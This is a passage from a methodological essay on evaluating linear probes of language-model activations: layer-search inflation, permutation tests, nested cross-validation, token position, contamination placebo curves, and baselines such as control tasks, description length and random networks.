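The formula for the cosine explains the pattern in AUROC. Replacing 5 negative examples with 1,750 removes nearly all of the 1/n₀ term and almost halves the error. In the illustration with Σ = I, this raises the AUROC of a mean-difference probe from 0.73 to 0.81. With 100 positive examples, using 1,750 negatives raises the AUROC only from 0.990 to 0.998, because it is already close to 1.

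Synthetic examples helped in small amounts. Tyagi and Heimersheim gave GPT-4o-mini the real spam emails and asked it to write more. For the five best probes, doubling the number of positives this way worked best, adding 0.026 to AUROC and 0.104 to recall, about as much as doubling the number of real examples did. Increasing the positives to ten or twenty times the original number usually made performance worse. This was especially true for probes that compare an activation with the two centroids, perhaps because many similar texts shift the positive centroid towards the style of the model that wrote them.

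The gains did not transfer reliably. On SMS messages, extra negative emails lowered recall even when they raised AUROC slightly. A monitor that must raise few false alarms depends on recall at a low false-positive rate, so the extra negatives made this kind of monitoring worse outside the training distribution.

The setting was also favourable in other ways. Tyagi and Heimersheim acknowledge that spam is an easy concept for a modern model, and they kept only emails that Gemma classified correctly when asked. Earlier work with far more labels had identified layer 20 as the best layer for the spam probe. The averages cover the five probes that scored best on the test data, and a developer with three positive examples could not have known which ones those were. She also could not have verified the result, because even if her probe detected five out of five held-out cases, the Wilson interval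 for its recall would start at 57%.

None of this refutes the main finding that a handful of positive examples can train a useful detector on these tasks. The 25-label classification results in *The Confidence Manifold* also support it. A detector only has to rank new inputs well, and many different weight vectors can do that. A team that wants to deploy a detector should use its scarce labels for testing, and doesn't need to decide which direction is correct.

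A claim that the model represents deception as a particular direction needs much more evidence, because it implies that another sample would give the same direction. Tyagi and Heimersheim measured only detection, so their results don't show whether it would. In the illustration with 5 positive and 1,750 negative examples, the probe's AUROC is 0.81, but the cosine between its direction and the true one is only 0.20. Two teams with separate samples of that size could both report a working deception probe, even though the expected cosine between their directions would be 0.04.

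## Choosing and reporting layers and token positions

The invented study took its 92% from one of 32 layers and one of many token positions, without explaining either choice. Searching over layers for the best result would have inflated that score. If the layer was fixed beforehand, the score is fair but describes only that layer. Inflation and narrow scope need separate fixes, since the first requires correcting the score for the search and the second requires probing more layers.

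### The best of 32 scores

Suppose that the activations contain no information about the labels. A probe then gets 17 or more of 24 held-out prompts right with a probability of 0.032, so at a single layer 17 would count as significant at the 5% level. If a researcher tries 32 layers and their scores are independent, the probability that at least one layer reaches 17 is

1 − (1 − 0.032)³² ≈ 0.65.

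The search also inflates the score of a probe that does detect something. Suppose the true accuracy is 80% at every layer. A single layer has an 11% chance of getting 22 or more of the 24 test prompts right, but the best of 32 independent layers has a 98% chance, and its average score is 95%. The invented study's 92% is therefore about what a search over 32 layers with 80% accuracy would produce. With 800 test prompts, the best layer would average only about 83%, because each score would be less noisy.

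The scores of real layers are not independent. Each layer adds its output to the residual stream, so h₂₁ is h₂₀ plus one layer's output, and a probe that misclassifies a prompt at one layer will often misclassify it at the next. Correlated layers give fewer chances of a lucky score, so the true probability of a false positive is below 0.65, but calculating it requires knowing the correlations.

### A permutation test on the maximum

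The label-permutation test can measure this probability if it repeats the search:

1. With the real labels, compute the held-out score at every layer and record the highest.
2. Shuffle the labels, keeping prompts from the same template together, and use the same shuffled labels at every layer.
3. Retrain and score the probe at every layer, and record the highest score, whichever layer it comes from.
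4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times and compute the p-value as before, counting the shuffles whose highest score is at least the real one.

Applying the same label shuffle to every layer leaves the activations unchanged, so the shuffled scores are correlated across layers much as the real ones are. Brain-imaging researchers use the same method to test thousands of locations in a scan. *Connectivity-based fixel enhancement*, which presents a method for analysing diffusion scans, permutes whole images to preserve these correlations. The paper also explains that the maximum is the right quantity to record because a set of tests contains a false positive exactly when its largest null score exceeds the threshold.

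*Permutation inference for the general linear model* describes how the same maxima also give a corrected p-value for each location. In a probing paper, researchers can draw the 95th percentile of these maxima as a horizontal line across the plot of score against layer. Every layer above the line is significant after correction.

The simpler Bonferroni correction multiplies each layer's p-value by the number of layers. With 200 shuffles, the smallest possible p-value is 0.005, and multiplying it by 32 layers gives 0.16, so no layer could reach significance. The test on the maximum can still reach 0.005 with the same 200 shuffles.

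Retraining the probes takes most of the computing time. With 32 layers, five folds and 1,000 shuffles, a researcher has to fit 160,000 probes. Braun avoids this in *Excess Separability* by using ridge regression, which predicts labels of ±1 by least squares with a penalty on large weights. For a fixed penalty, the held-out predictions are a matrix times the vector of labels. The matrix depends only on the activations, so the researcher can compute it once per layer and multiply it by each set of shuffled labels. With 1,000 items per class and 2,048 dimensions, 2,000 shuffles took 2.4 seconds, compared with a projected 1.9 hours of refitting.

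Each shuffle has to repeat the researcher's whole search, including the search over token positions and types of probe. *Do Knowledge and Reasoning Oriented Benchmarks Induce Stable Representation Signatures in LLMs?* (2026) picks the maximum again in every permutation, from all the combinations it specified in advance. *Borrowed Geometry* (2026) found that four attention heads important to a task were all among the 38, out of 192, with the highest text-copying scores. With the type of score and the cutoff of 38 held fixed, the p-value was 0.0013. When each permutation could also choose among three types of score and three cutoffs, the p-value rose about tenfold to 0.0133, which is still significant.

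Some papers group layers together so that they have fewer tests to correct for. *Signatures of semantic search in the activations of large language models* (2026) divides each model's layers into five depth bins and applies the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of false positives among the significant results. This suits a claim such as "the effect occurs in the middle of the network". It protects less well against error in a headline claim about one layer, because the procedure allows some false positives.

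### Estimating the score after a search

A corrected p-value can show that some layer carries a signal, but the best layer's score remains inflated. To estimate the accuracy, a researcher can use nested cross-validation. She sets aside one group of templates and runs cross-validation on the rest to find the best layer. She then fits a probe at that layer to all of the rest and scores it once on the group she set aside. She repeats this for every group and averages the scores.

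The standard demonstration of this problem comes from gene-expression research. In *Bias in error estimation when using cross-validation for model selection*, Varma and Simon (2006) created random datasets in which the two classes did not differ, tuned classifiers to minimise the cross-validation error and measured the error on independent data. According to *Cross-validation pitfalls when selecting and assessing regression and classification models*, their results show how much the tuned classifier's cross-validation error can understate its true error, while nested cross-validation gives an almost unbiased estimate.

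*Optimal classifier selection and negative bias in error rate estimation* points out that the nested score averages results obtained with different settings. The selected layer may be 18 in one fold and 23 in another, so the score measures the whole procedure of selecting a layer and fitting a probe, not the performance of layer 20 alone. A paper that reports the score should say this and list the layer selected in each fold.

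A researcher with more data can use one part to choose the layer and another to report the score. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) picks the layer, out of 32, with the highest cross-validated AUROC on the training data, taking the earliest if there is a tie, and then tests the probe on separate datasets. The tie rule matters when several layers score close to 1.

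Selection bias is sometimes negligible. Acharya, Rimal and colleagues (2026), in *Character Information in Language Models*, probed 16 models for facts about the spelling of words, using 12 layers and 800 examples per task. For each test fold, they chose the layer using the other folds. The best layer's ordinary score was only 0.001 to 0.019 higher than this held-out score, depending on the task. That fits the earlier calculation, in which scores on 800 test prompts had too little noise for choosing the best layer to inflate the result much.

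The choice of layer matters little when scores are similar across layers. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026), the AUROC for each model and concept varied by at most 0.04 between layers from three eighths of the model's depth onward. Choosing the best direction at each layer on one held-out split and reporting its score on another barely changed the results.

Cho and colleagues also report negligible bias, but the differences they found, +0.005 and −0.026 in AUROC, don't measure how much a search over layers inflates a score. The main text says that the inner loop selected both the layer and the number of PLS dimensions. According to the appendix, it searched only over the number of dimensions, on two models, and the comparison was with a fixed choice of eight dimensions instead of the best-scoring number.

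### What one layer can show

A result from a single layer needs no correction for the choice of layer if the researchers fixed the layer before anyone looked at the data. *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026) is unusually open in reporting that the fixed setting in its main analysis was chosen after a sweep over settings. The paper tested whether a 32-billion-parameter model could locate a vector that researchers had added to its activations. At the fixed setting, a probe located the vector in 83.1% of cases, and the model's own answers were right in 37.7%. With a setting chosen to suit the model's answers, they were right in 89.6%. The large gap between the probe's accuracy and the model's was therefore partly due to the choice of setting.

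Results from a single layer, even a genuinely fixed one, don't support claims about the whole model. Tyagi and Heimersheim probed one layer per model and list this among their limitations, because nobody knows in advance which layer is best for a concept. No layer is a safe default either. Cho and colleagues' best layers ranged from about the middle of the network to the last layer. *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (2026) examined social bias in two small models, GPT-2 Small and BERT-base. The last layer was never the best, and layer 1 or 2 was best in five of eight combinations of model and bias type.

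If a linear probe performs at chance at layer 20, that is weak evidence that the concept is absent from the model. A linear probe might decode the concept at layer 8 or at another token position, or decoding it might require a nonlinear probe. To support a claim of absence, a researcher needs null results across layers and positions, and an estimate of the smallest effect the probe could have detected.

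A high probe score at layer 20 doesn't show that layer 20 computed the concept, since an earlier layer may have written it into the residual stream. Knowing which layer scored highest adds little, because a tiny fluctuation can move the peak when the curve is flat. In Goel and colleagues' study of arithmetic errors, the best final-token layer for Qwen2.5-3B was layer 22 in one analysis and layer 26 in another, with AUROCs of 0.994 and 0.995 respectively. Their two models with three billion parameters peaked at 39% and 61% of the depth, and their largest model, with eight billion, peaked at 47%, which doesn't fit their claim that the peak gets deeper as models get larger.

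Later layers can also discard what a probe finds. Walker, Humayun and colleagues (2026), in *The Linear Centroids Hypothesis*, illustrate this with a ReLU network, in which each unit outputs zero if its input is negative. Two groups of inputs may be perfectly separable at one layer, but if the next layer has a large enough negative bias, every unit outputs zero and the groups become identical. Transformers lose information less abruptly because the residual stream keeps its earlier terms. A later layer has to cancel a term by adding its opposite, or obscure it by adding larger ones. In one of Braun's simulated residual streams, a probe used a difference written in at the embedding layer to classify 75% of items correctly at that layer, but only 66% at the final layer, after the layers in between had added noise.

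### Which token the probe reads

Token position raises both problems again. Probing the last token, the answer token and the average over tokens at each of 32 layers produces 96 scores, and a test of the highest score must account for all of them. Results at different positions also support different claims.

Acharya and colleagues designed their spelling study to separate such claims. They probed the tokens of a word such as "cat" in the sentence *The word "cat" appears in this sentence*, which contains no task. They also probed the final token of that sentence and the final token of a prompt that contains a task, such as giving the word's last letter. They measured how far probe accuracy exceeded that of the best classifier trained only on simple properties of the word, such as its length.

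The word's own tokens encoded its last letter in all 16 models, and about 70% of that signal was already in the token embeddings. In the smallest model, Qwen3-0.6B, probe accuracy was 0.307 above the baseline at the word and 0.257 above it at the final token of the question. In the much larger phi-4, the figures were 0.344 and 0.434. Only the signal at the final token grew reliably with model size, so a researcher who probed only the word would have missed this growth, which came from the second half of the network.

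By contrast, probes could not decode the word's length above the baseline at the word's own tokens, but at the end of the question, with three worked examples in the prompt, their accuracy was 0.383 above it. Probing only the word's own tokens would have missed this. Acharya and colleagues leave open whether the late signal reflects computation, the combining of several tokens or a change to a format that a linear probe can decode.

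The last token's representation can include information from the whole prompt in later layers, but at the embedding layer it encodes only the token's identity. If every prompt ends with the same token, a probe at the embedding layer must score exactly at chance. Goel and colleagues found an AUROC of 0.500 there and an increase of about 0.4 after one layer, and they infer that the signal comes from computation rather than token identity. But attention in the first layer could produce the same increase by copying information about the altered number to the last position.

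**Averaging over all tokens** provides a check on that explanation. At the embedding layer, the average reflects only which tokens the prompt contains, because the network has not processed them yet. Goel and colleagues report an AUROC of about 0.91 there, so the wording of the prompts alone must separate the two classes quite well. They attribute the score to tokens that follow the error, after the network has processed it, but that cannot explain a result at the embedding layer. The probe's later scores of 0.98 and above should be compared with 0.91 rather than with chance, which is 0.5.

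Averaging over tokens can also hide a signal. If only one token in a 50-token prompt carries a concept, averaging divides its shift by 50 and adds variation from the other 49 tokens. If prompts in one class are longer, averaging shrinks the same shift more in that class.

Activations at the answer token partly reflect how well the model can answer the question, which is why Braun reads activations before the answer. Matching the two sets of questions for difficulty does not solve this problem. If a model saw one set during training and therefore answers it better, a probe that reads activations after the answer may separate the sets by detecting the better performance. In that case, the probe only detects the accuracy difference that contamination was supposed to explain, and provides no independent evidence of its cause.

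Braun recommends reporting scores from both before and after the answer, since a large gap suggests that the later probe measures competence. This argument is untested, and the preprint lists a test of it among future experiments. Probing after the answer is still legitimate when the claim is about the answer. Cho and colleagues' probes can show that the activations distinguish correct from incorrect answers once the model has processed them, but not that the model encoded the correct answer beforehand.

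### Layer curves that rise without the concept

Plotting the score at every layer avoids relying on a single layer, but the shape of the curve can also be misleading. The best evidence for this is *Excess Separability*, a single-author preprint from August 2026 by Florian Braun (not the Braun who wrote the steering-vector thesis).

Braun tests for contamination, meaning benchmark questions that a model saw during training, by training a probe at each layer to separate suspect questions from reference questions that the model should not have seen. One possible statistic is the best layer's accuracy minus the accuracy of a control classifier that uses surface features and other controls. In simulations without contamination, this statistic falsely indicated contamination 3% of the time when the control classifier had 96 features, but 99% of the time when it had 1,200. The larger classifier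 was harder to fit and scored lower, which made the probe look better by comparison.

The preprint therefore tests whether accuracy rises with depth. It uses the contrast Σ wₗAₗ, where Aₗ is the probe's accuracy at layer l and the weights wₗ increase with depth and add up to zero. Subtracting the same control score N from every layer doesn't change the contrast, because Σ wₗ(Aₗ − N) = Σ wₗAₗ, so the size of the control classifier doesn't affect the result.

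This contrast is reliable only if differences in wording are equally easy to decode at every layer. When Braun simulated wording differences that became 50% easier to decode with depth, the test had a false-alarm rate of 72%, and when the differences became harder to decode instead, it could no longer detect real contamination.

To correct for this, Braun measures a placebo curve. He splits part of the reference set into two halves that differ in some surface property, and adjusts the split until the halves are about as separable at the embedding layer as the suspect and reference sets. The model should have seen neither half, so contamination can't explain how well a probe separates them. If Pₗ is its accuracy at layer l, the recentred contrast is

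T = Σ wₗ(Aₗ − Pₗ).

In the simulations, recentring cut the false-alarm rate from 72% to 5%. It requires a reference set twice as large as the suspect set, because a placebo curve based on half as many items raised the false-alarm rate to 22%.

Braun then ran the procedure on two Pythia models, with 160 and 410 million parameters. On well-matched texts, the placebo accuracy varied by 2.7 to 3.9 percentage points across layers. On WikiMIA, the dataset split by date, it varied by 12.6 points in the larger model and 29.1 in the smaller one, rising steeply to a peak in the middle layers and then falling. A difference in wording was enough to produce this peak, which many researchers would take as a sign that the middle layers compute something.

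Braun reports a correlation of 0.87 between how well the control classifier separates two sets and how much the placebo curve varies. That figure comes from six audits, four with well-matched texts and two with WikiMIA, so it mostly reflects the difference between those two groups.

### When the correction is noisier than the result

The most informative audits used a model with 1.4 billion parameters whose developers had added randomly chosen questions from PIQA, a benchmark of everyday physical reasoning, to its training data. Because the selection was random, the inserted and withheld questions did not differ systematically in wording, and the control classifier was right only about 51% of the time. Braun tested versions of the model trained on each inserted question 7 or 50 times, and applied the probe to either the full record or only the question.

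| Copies in training data | Text the probe reads | p with the placebo curve fixed | Spread of correction ÷ spread of null | p with the correction's variance included |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | Full record | 0.210 | 1.30 | 0.312 |
| 50 | Question only | 0.080 | 1.56 | 0.221 |
| 7 | Full record | 0.0075 | 1.31 | 0.0745 |
| 7 | Question only | 0.909 | 1.30 | 0.803 |

The p-value of 0.0075 looked like a detection and would have remained significant after a Bonferroni correction for four audits (4 × 0.0075 = 0.03). But the permutation test didn't account for error in the placebo curve, which was estimated from one random split of the reference set. Braun re-estimated the curve with eight splits. The standard deviation of the placebo correction was 1.31 times that of the shuffled contrasts, so subtracting it added more noise than the test had allowed for.

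If the two sources of error are independent, their variances add, and the total standard deviation is √(1 + 1.31²) ≈ 1.65 times the original. For a normal null distribution, a p-value of 0.0075 corresponds to a result 2.43 standard deviations above the mean. Dividing by 1.65 gives 1.47 standard deviations, or a p-value of about 0.07. Braun's calculation, which adds random noise of the measured size to each shuffled contrast, gives 0.0745.

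Other results suggested a false alarm. The effect appeared with 7 copies but not with 50, it changed sign when the probe read only the question, and it was absent without the recentring. Braun therefore reports no contamination in any of the four audits.

This does not prove that the model had no internal trace of the questions. The contrast can't detect a signal that is equally strong at every layer, and without models trained on a range of known exposures, we can't know how many copies it would take to produce a detectable signal. The wider null distribution is also approximate, because the placebo curve and the main comparison share some reference items and eight splits give only a rough estimate of the variance. The evidence comes from small models and a statistical procedure that only its inventor has tested. But whenever researchers subtract an estimated baseline from a probe's score,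 the p-value should account for the baseline's uncertainty.

### What to report

A paper should show the score at every layer, starting with the embedding layer, for each token position it uses. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) nearly does this. It reports the balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies in the two classes) of probes trained on a 70-billion-parameter model to predict which prompts would derail its responses. The scores were 0.63 at layer 0, 0.74 at layer 20 and 0.83 to 0.87 from layer 36 to 76. They show that the result doesn't depend on the peak of 0.866 and that some of the signal was already present at layer 0.

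Each layer also needs its own chance level. *Where meaning lives* (2026) predicted human ratings of words from activations. When the ratings were shuffled, R² was between −0.58 and −0.01. R², the share of variance that a prediction explains, can be negative on new data. A reader who took zero as chance would have underestimated some of the real effects.

The paper should state how and on which data the researchers chose the layer and position, and how many combinations they tried. That determines what they can write:

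| Design | Sentence it permits |
|---|---|
| One layer and position, fixed before seeing the data | "The label is decodable at layer 20 from the final token." |
| Best of 32 layers, scored on the same data | "The highest of 32 scores was 92%." |
| Best of 32 layers, with a permutation test on the maximum | "The label is decodable at one or more layers." |
| Nested cross-validation | "Choosing a layer by this rule and fitting a probe gives this accuracy on new templates." |
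| Whole curve, compared with averaged token embeddings | "The label is more decodable at these layers than from the tokens alone." |
| Whole curve, repeated in a second model | "Both models show this pattern." |

None of these designs permits "the model computes the concept at layer 20".

For the last row, the researcher should repeat the whole curve on the second model with the same selection rule instead of reusing the first model's layer number. Layer 20 is nearly two thirds of the way through a 32-layer model but only a quarter of the way through an 80-layer one. Plotting layers as a share of total depth makes the curves easier to compare but doesn't guarantee they will match. Braun's two Pythia models belong to the same family and read the same WikiMIA texts, yet one placebo curve varied more than twice as much as the other.

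## Comparing the probe with suitable baselines

The invented study compared its probe's 92% accuracy only with the 50% expected from guessing. A probe can beat guessing for reasons unrelated to what the network learned, and testing for each reason requires a different baseline.

A coreference task shows how much the choice of baseline matters. The probe receives activations for two phrases, such as "the followers" and "they", and predicts whether both refer to the same thing. In *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, Voita and Titov (2020) used activations from ELMo, a 2018 language model with two recurrent layers above its word embeddings. The probe was right 92.9% of the time with activations from the first recurrent layer. However, *Implications of Annotation Artifacts in Edge Probing Test Datasets* (Ray Choudhury and Kalra, 2023) reports that the correct answer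 is "no" for 78.3% of the test pairs. Voita and Titov's probe reached 89.9% with the embeddings alone, and 90.7% with trained embeddings and random weights in the layers above. Using the trained first layer therefore beats always answering "no" by 14.6 percentage points, but beats using random layers by only 2.2.

| Baseline | Question it answers | Claim it protects |
|---|---|---|
| Majority class | How often is the most common label correct? | The label is decodable at all |
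| Control task | How well could this probe do by memorising items that recur? | The score reflects the activations and not the probe's capacity |
| Embedding layer | What can the probe read before any layer has processed the tokens? | The label is more decodable after processing |
| Randomly initialised network | What does this architecture pass on without training? | Training made the label more decodable |
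| Partly re-randomised network | What remains when only some trained weights are replaced? | The replaced layers learned something relevant |

A text-only classifier, the earlier test for surface confounds, belongs beside these five.

### Control tasks and selectivity

Hewitt and Liang (2019) introduced control tasks in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, which studied probes that predict part-of-speech tags, such as singular noun or past-tense verb, from ELMo's activations. Such a probe might detect the word "dog" in an activation and memorise that "dog" is a noun, even if the network encodes nothing about grammar.

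To measure how accurate a probe can be by memorising, Hewitt and Liang created a control task by randomly assigning each distinct word one of the 45 tags. Tags that are common in the real data were more likely to be chosen. If "the" is assigned tag 10, every "the" in the corpus gets tag 10, whatever the context. No network can have learned these assignments in advance, so a probe can predict them only by identifying the word and memorising its tag. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

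The following results come from ELMo's first layer, with about 40,000 training sentences.

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Linear, weight matrix of rank 10 | 97.0% | 64.0% | 33.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

Compared with the linear probe, the large multilayer probe gains 0.1 percentage points on the real tags and 21.6 on the random ones. The gain on real tags could therefore come from memorising words. Shrinking the hidden layer to 10 units barely reduces accuracy and makes the probe much more selective. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, was the most popular way to limit the complexity of such probes, but it did not reliably improve selectivity.

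Selectivity is harder to interpret when it is used to compare layers. At ELMo's second layer, the linear probe was slightly less accurate (96.6%) but more selective (31.4) than at the first. Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer's higher accuracy may come from easier access to word identity. However, a layer can also be more selective only because it has lost information about word identity, without having gained any about grammar. The accompanying blog post, Stanford NLP's *Designing and Interpreting Probes*, therefore treats the question of which layer better represents parts of speech as reopened.

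### Counting the effort of extraction

Voita and Titov proposed measuring how hard the labels are to extract, as well as how accurately a probe predicts them. In their setup, a sender has the activations and the labels, a receiver has only the activations, and the sender wants to transmit the labels in as few bits as possible. If both have a probe that assigns probability p to the correct label, sending that label takes −log₂ p bits, which is 1 bit for p = 0.5 and 0.07 bits for p = 0.95.

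The receiver does not have the trained probe, so the total must somehow include the cost of the probe too. In the version called online coding, both sides agree on a type of probe and a training procedure, and the sender transmits the labels in blocks. The first block, of t₁ labels, costs log₂ K bits per label, where K is the number of classes. Both sides then train the same probe on the labels sent so far and use it to encode the next block, and so on. The total description length is

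L = t₁ log₂ K − Σ log₂ p(yⱼ | hⱼ),

where the sum covers every label yⱼ after the first block, and p comes from the probe trained on all earlier blocks.

Suppose the sender transmits the invented study's 96 training labels using activations from two different networks. For simplicity, each probe assigns the same probability to every correct label in a block.

| Labels sent | Labels used for training | Network A: probability | Network A: bits | Network B: probability | Network B: bits |
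|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–6 | 0 | 0.50 | 6.0 | 0.50 | 6.0 |
| 7–12 | 6 | 0.80 | 1.9 | 0.50 | 6.0 |
| 13–24 | 12 | 0.90 | 1.8 | 0.50 | 12.0 |
| 25–48 | 24 | 0.95 | 1.8 | 0.60 | 17.7 |
| 49–96 | 48 | 0.95 | 3.6 | 0.80 | 15.5 |

The total description length is about 15 bits for network A and 57 for network B, compared with 96 bits without a probe. After training on all 96 labels, both probes might be equally accurate on new prompts. Their description lengths differ because the probe on network A learned the pattern from a few examples, while the probe on network B required dozens.

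Real data show similar differences. At ELMo's embedding layer, a probe with two hidden layers was more accurate on Hewitt and Liang's random tags (96.3%) than on the real ones (93.7%), but the random tags took 302,000 bits to transmit, compared with 173,000 for the real ones. Of ten probe designs tested at this layer, eight were more accurate on the random tags, but none had a shorter description length for them. Voita and Titov also tried a second code that directly counts the bits needed to describe the probe's weights. It gave similar totals, and its training procedure removed unneeded units. At the embedding layer, the probe's two hidden layers kept 33 and 49 units for the real tags but 214 and 137 for the random ones.

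Ray Choudhury and Kalra doubt that simple probes need this method. For a probe with k weights and a large number n of labels, describing the probe takes roughly (k/2) log₂ n bits, whichever network supplied the activations. Any difference between two networks would come only from how well the probe fits. The argument is reasonable for linear probes on the largest of their datasets, which has two million training examples, but Voita and Titov's probes had hidden layers. The argument also fails for small samples. With 4,097 weights and 96 labels, the formula gives about 13,500 bits for the probe, while the labels can be sent directly in 96 bits.

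Description length doesn't rule out confounds, since the labels compress just as well when the probe reads a confound that is easy to decode.

### Labels for whole sentences

Hewitt and Liang's method depends on words that recur. If a share s of the test items also occur in the training data and guessing is right with probability c, the most a probe can expect to score on the control task is

s + (1 − s)c.

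In studies of deception or refusal, researchers label whole prompts, and usually no prompt occurs twice. Then s = 0, and a probe of any size scores at chance on the control task. Selectivity then equals accuracy minus chance, so it no longer measures the probe's capacity.

*Refit the Probe* (2026), for example, created control labels by shuffling whole label sequences between inputs. On a task of classifying a count as odd or even, the average control scores stayed within 0.2 percentage points of 50%. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), which probes for the number of characters in a word, uses different words for training and testing and concludes that control tasks do not apply to this setup.

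Comparing a probe with one trained on random labels can give false reassurance. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) predicts DeepSeek-R1's final answers to multiple-choice questions with a probe that can combine information from many of the model's reasoning tokens. The probe was right 88.0% of the time, compared with 28.2% for an identical probe trained on random labels. The paper uses this comparison to check that the probe reads the answer from the activations instead of working it out itself. But no probe can predict random labels for new questions, so even one that could solve the questions would score about 25% on those labels. Training the same probe on token embeddings, or on the activations of a random network, would be a better test.

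A control task can still work for sentence-level labels if something else recurs. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* uses probes to predict whether an activation taken from a model's written reasoning will recover the correct answer when the researchers transplant it. Activations from earlier in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well by detecting position alone. One control task gives all activations at the same position the same random label. Another shuffles the real labels within each position, preserving each position's success rate. All 50 probes in the main analysis beat the second control, by an average of 0.284 AUROC for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B, so position does not fully explain their scores.

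*Learning to Read Out* (2026) applies the same idea to several confounds at once by shuffling labels only among tokens of similar frequency, length and type. A researcher with sentence-level labels could shuffle among prompts of similar length and topic. If a confound always matches the label, this shuffle leaves the labels unchanged and the control scores as high as the real probe, which correctly shows that the confound could explain the real probe's score.

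The invented study reuses templates across prompts, so the earlier test that shuffled labels between whole templates also works as a control task if every template has prompts in both the training and the test data. For this purpose, the researcher reports the probe's accuracy on the shuffled labels instead of a p-value.

Description length carries over more easily because it doesn't require anything to recur. In a small study, the total length depends on the order of the prompts, so it is worth averaging over several orders. Prompts from the same template should also stay in one block, or the labels of near-copies in later blocks will add almost nothing to the total.

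### Three experiments with random networks

A control task replaces the labels that the probe is trained to predict. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes three experiments that replace the network's weights instead. Each uses ten-fold cross-validation to compare probes on a trained network with probes on 100 randomised versions of it. The p-value is calculated in the same way as for shuffled labels, with the randomised networks in place of the shuffles.

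| Task | Network and data | Weights randomised | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film reviews | BERT, averaged over tokens, 1,000 sentences | All | Every layer beats guessing, but none is distinguishable from the random networks |
| Part-of-speech tags | BERT, individual tokens, 500 sentences | All | Only the middle layers beat the random networks |
| Latitude and longitude of places | Pythia-160m, averaged over the tokens of each name | All except the embeddings | The final layers beat the random networks |

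A version of BERT, an early transformer from Google, can support a sentiment probe even with random weights, because they don't erase the input. Each word still has its own vector, so the average over a sentence works like a compressed word count, and words such as "awful" strongly predict sentiment. With 1,000 sentences, BERT's trained weights gave a linear probe no detectable advantage over random ones. This doesn't mean that BERT fails to encode sentiment. The trained network's advantage grew in the later layers, and a larger sample might have made it detectable.

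For part-of-speech tags, the trained network had a much smaller advantage over random networks than over a baseline that always chose the most common tag. The paper warns against concluding that the remaining layers lack grammatical information. The relevant measure, according to the paper, is how much the trained network adds to what the input already provides.

The third experiment re-examines evidence that language models contain a map of the world. Pythia's embeddings predicted places' coordinates with an R² of about 0.45 before any layer had processed the names. This is plausible because pieces of names, such as "San" and "burg", hint at a region. Passing the embeddings through random layers reduced R² to about 0.38 by the last layer. The trained network's final layers scored about 25 standard deviations above the random ones.

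The figure of 25 depends on how much the random networks vary as well as on the size of the improvement. It corresponds to a gain of 0.025 if their R² values have a standard deviation of 0.001, but a gain of 0.1 if the standard deviation is 0.004, so a paper should report the gain itself. Showing that the trained layers made location more decodable than it was in the embeddings requires an R² above 0.45, not just above 0.38.

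Random networks can score above chance in larger models too. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) searched for interpretable features in trained models and in untrained copies. The average AUROC was 0.801 for Qwen 3.5-4B and 0.608 for its untrained copy. For Mistral 7B, the averages were 0.844 and 0.679. The paper attributes the untrained scores to similarities between embeddings that survive random projections. It used only one untrained copy of each model, so its results don't show how much the scores vary from one untrained copy to another.

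### Whether a random network is too strict a baseline

One objection to comparing trained networks with random ones is that random networks preserve word identity unusually well, which makes it easy for a probe to memorise labels. A trained network may have replaced word identity with something more abstract, in which case a probe trained on it may score no better than one trained on a random network.

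Hewitt and Liang's results support the objection. They compared ELMo's second layer with an untrained recurrent network that received ELMo's trained embeddings. Linear probes tagged parts of speech with 96.6% accuracy on ELMo and 96.3% on the untrained network. Probes with a hidden layer scored 97.0% and 97.1%. On the random tags, the linear probe scored about 65% with ELMo and 76% with the untrained network, so word identity was harder to read from ELMo. Hewitt and Liang infer that the part-of-speech probe must have relied on something ELMo had learned, which the part-of-speech scores alone would not show.

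If a probe scores as well on a random network as on a trained one, that doesn't prove that the trained network lacks the information, or even that training contributed nothing. But the score is then no evidence of learned computation, so the researcher needs other evidence. She can compare description lengths, since memorising many separate words takes more examples than learning a general rule. In Voita and Titov's tests on part-of-speech tags, probe accuracy was 97.8% on ELMo's trained first layer and 95.7% on the random one, but encoding the labels took 192,000 bits with the trained layer and 294,000 with the random one. She can also give both probes fewer training examples, or test them on items that they can't solve by memorisation.

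### Test items that memorisation can solve

Ray Choudhury and Kalra used the last of these approaches on 17 edge-probing datasets. In edge probing, a probe receives only the activations of one or two phrases and predicts a grammatical or semantic label. Many test phrases also occurred in the training data with only one label. The researchers removed the items that a probe could solve by recalling that label, then compared BERT with a randomly initialised copy. The table shows accuracy for probes with one hidden layer. The figures for all items were calculated from the percentage drops that the paper reports.

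| Task | BERT, all items | Random, all items | BERT, filtered | Random, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part-of-speech tags (OntoNotes) | 97% | 80% | 83% | 28% |
| Names of people, places and organisations (CoNLL-2003) | 97% | 85% | 87% | 57% |
| Type of grammatical link between two words (Penn Treebank) | 93% | 65% | 87% | 44% |
| Whether two words are linked (Penn Treebank) | 90% | 82% | 87% | 80% |

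On the first three tasks, the random network lost far more accuracy than BERT. Filtering hurt the random networks more on 11 of the 17 datasets, and afterwards the trained networks were ahead on almost all of them. Much of the random networks' success had therefore come from test items that could be solved by memorisation. The last row is an exception, since the filter barely affected either network.

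These results don't show that BERT's layers are responsible for the difference, because the random copies also had random embeddings. Trained embeddings give similar vectors to words with similar uses, so they can help a probe with words it hasn't seen. On the same part-of-speech dataset, Voita and Titov's random network, which kept ELMo's trained embeddings, reached 95.7% before filtering, far above the 80% in the table. The models and probes differ, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests trained embeddings account for much of the near-tie in Voita and Titov's results. Filtering the test data while keeping the trained embeddings in the random network would separate the two explanations.

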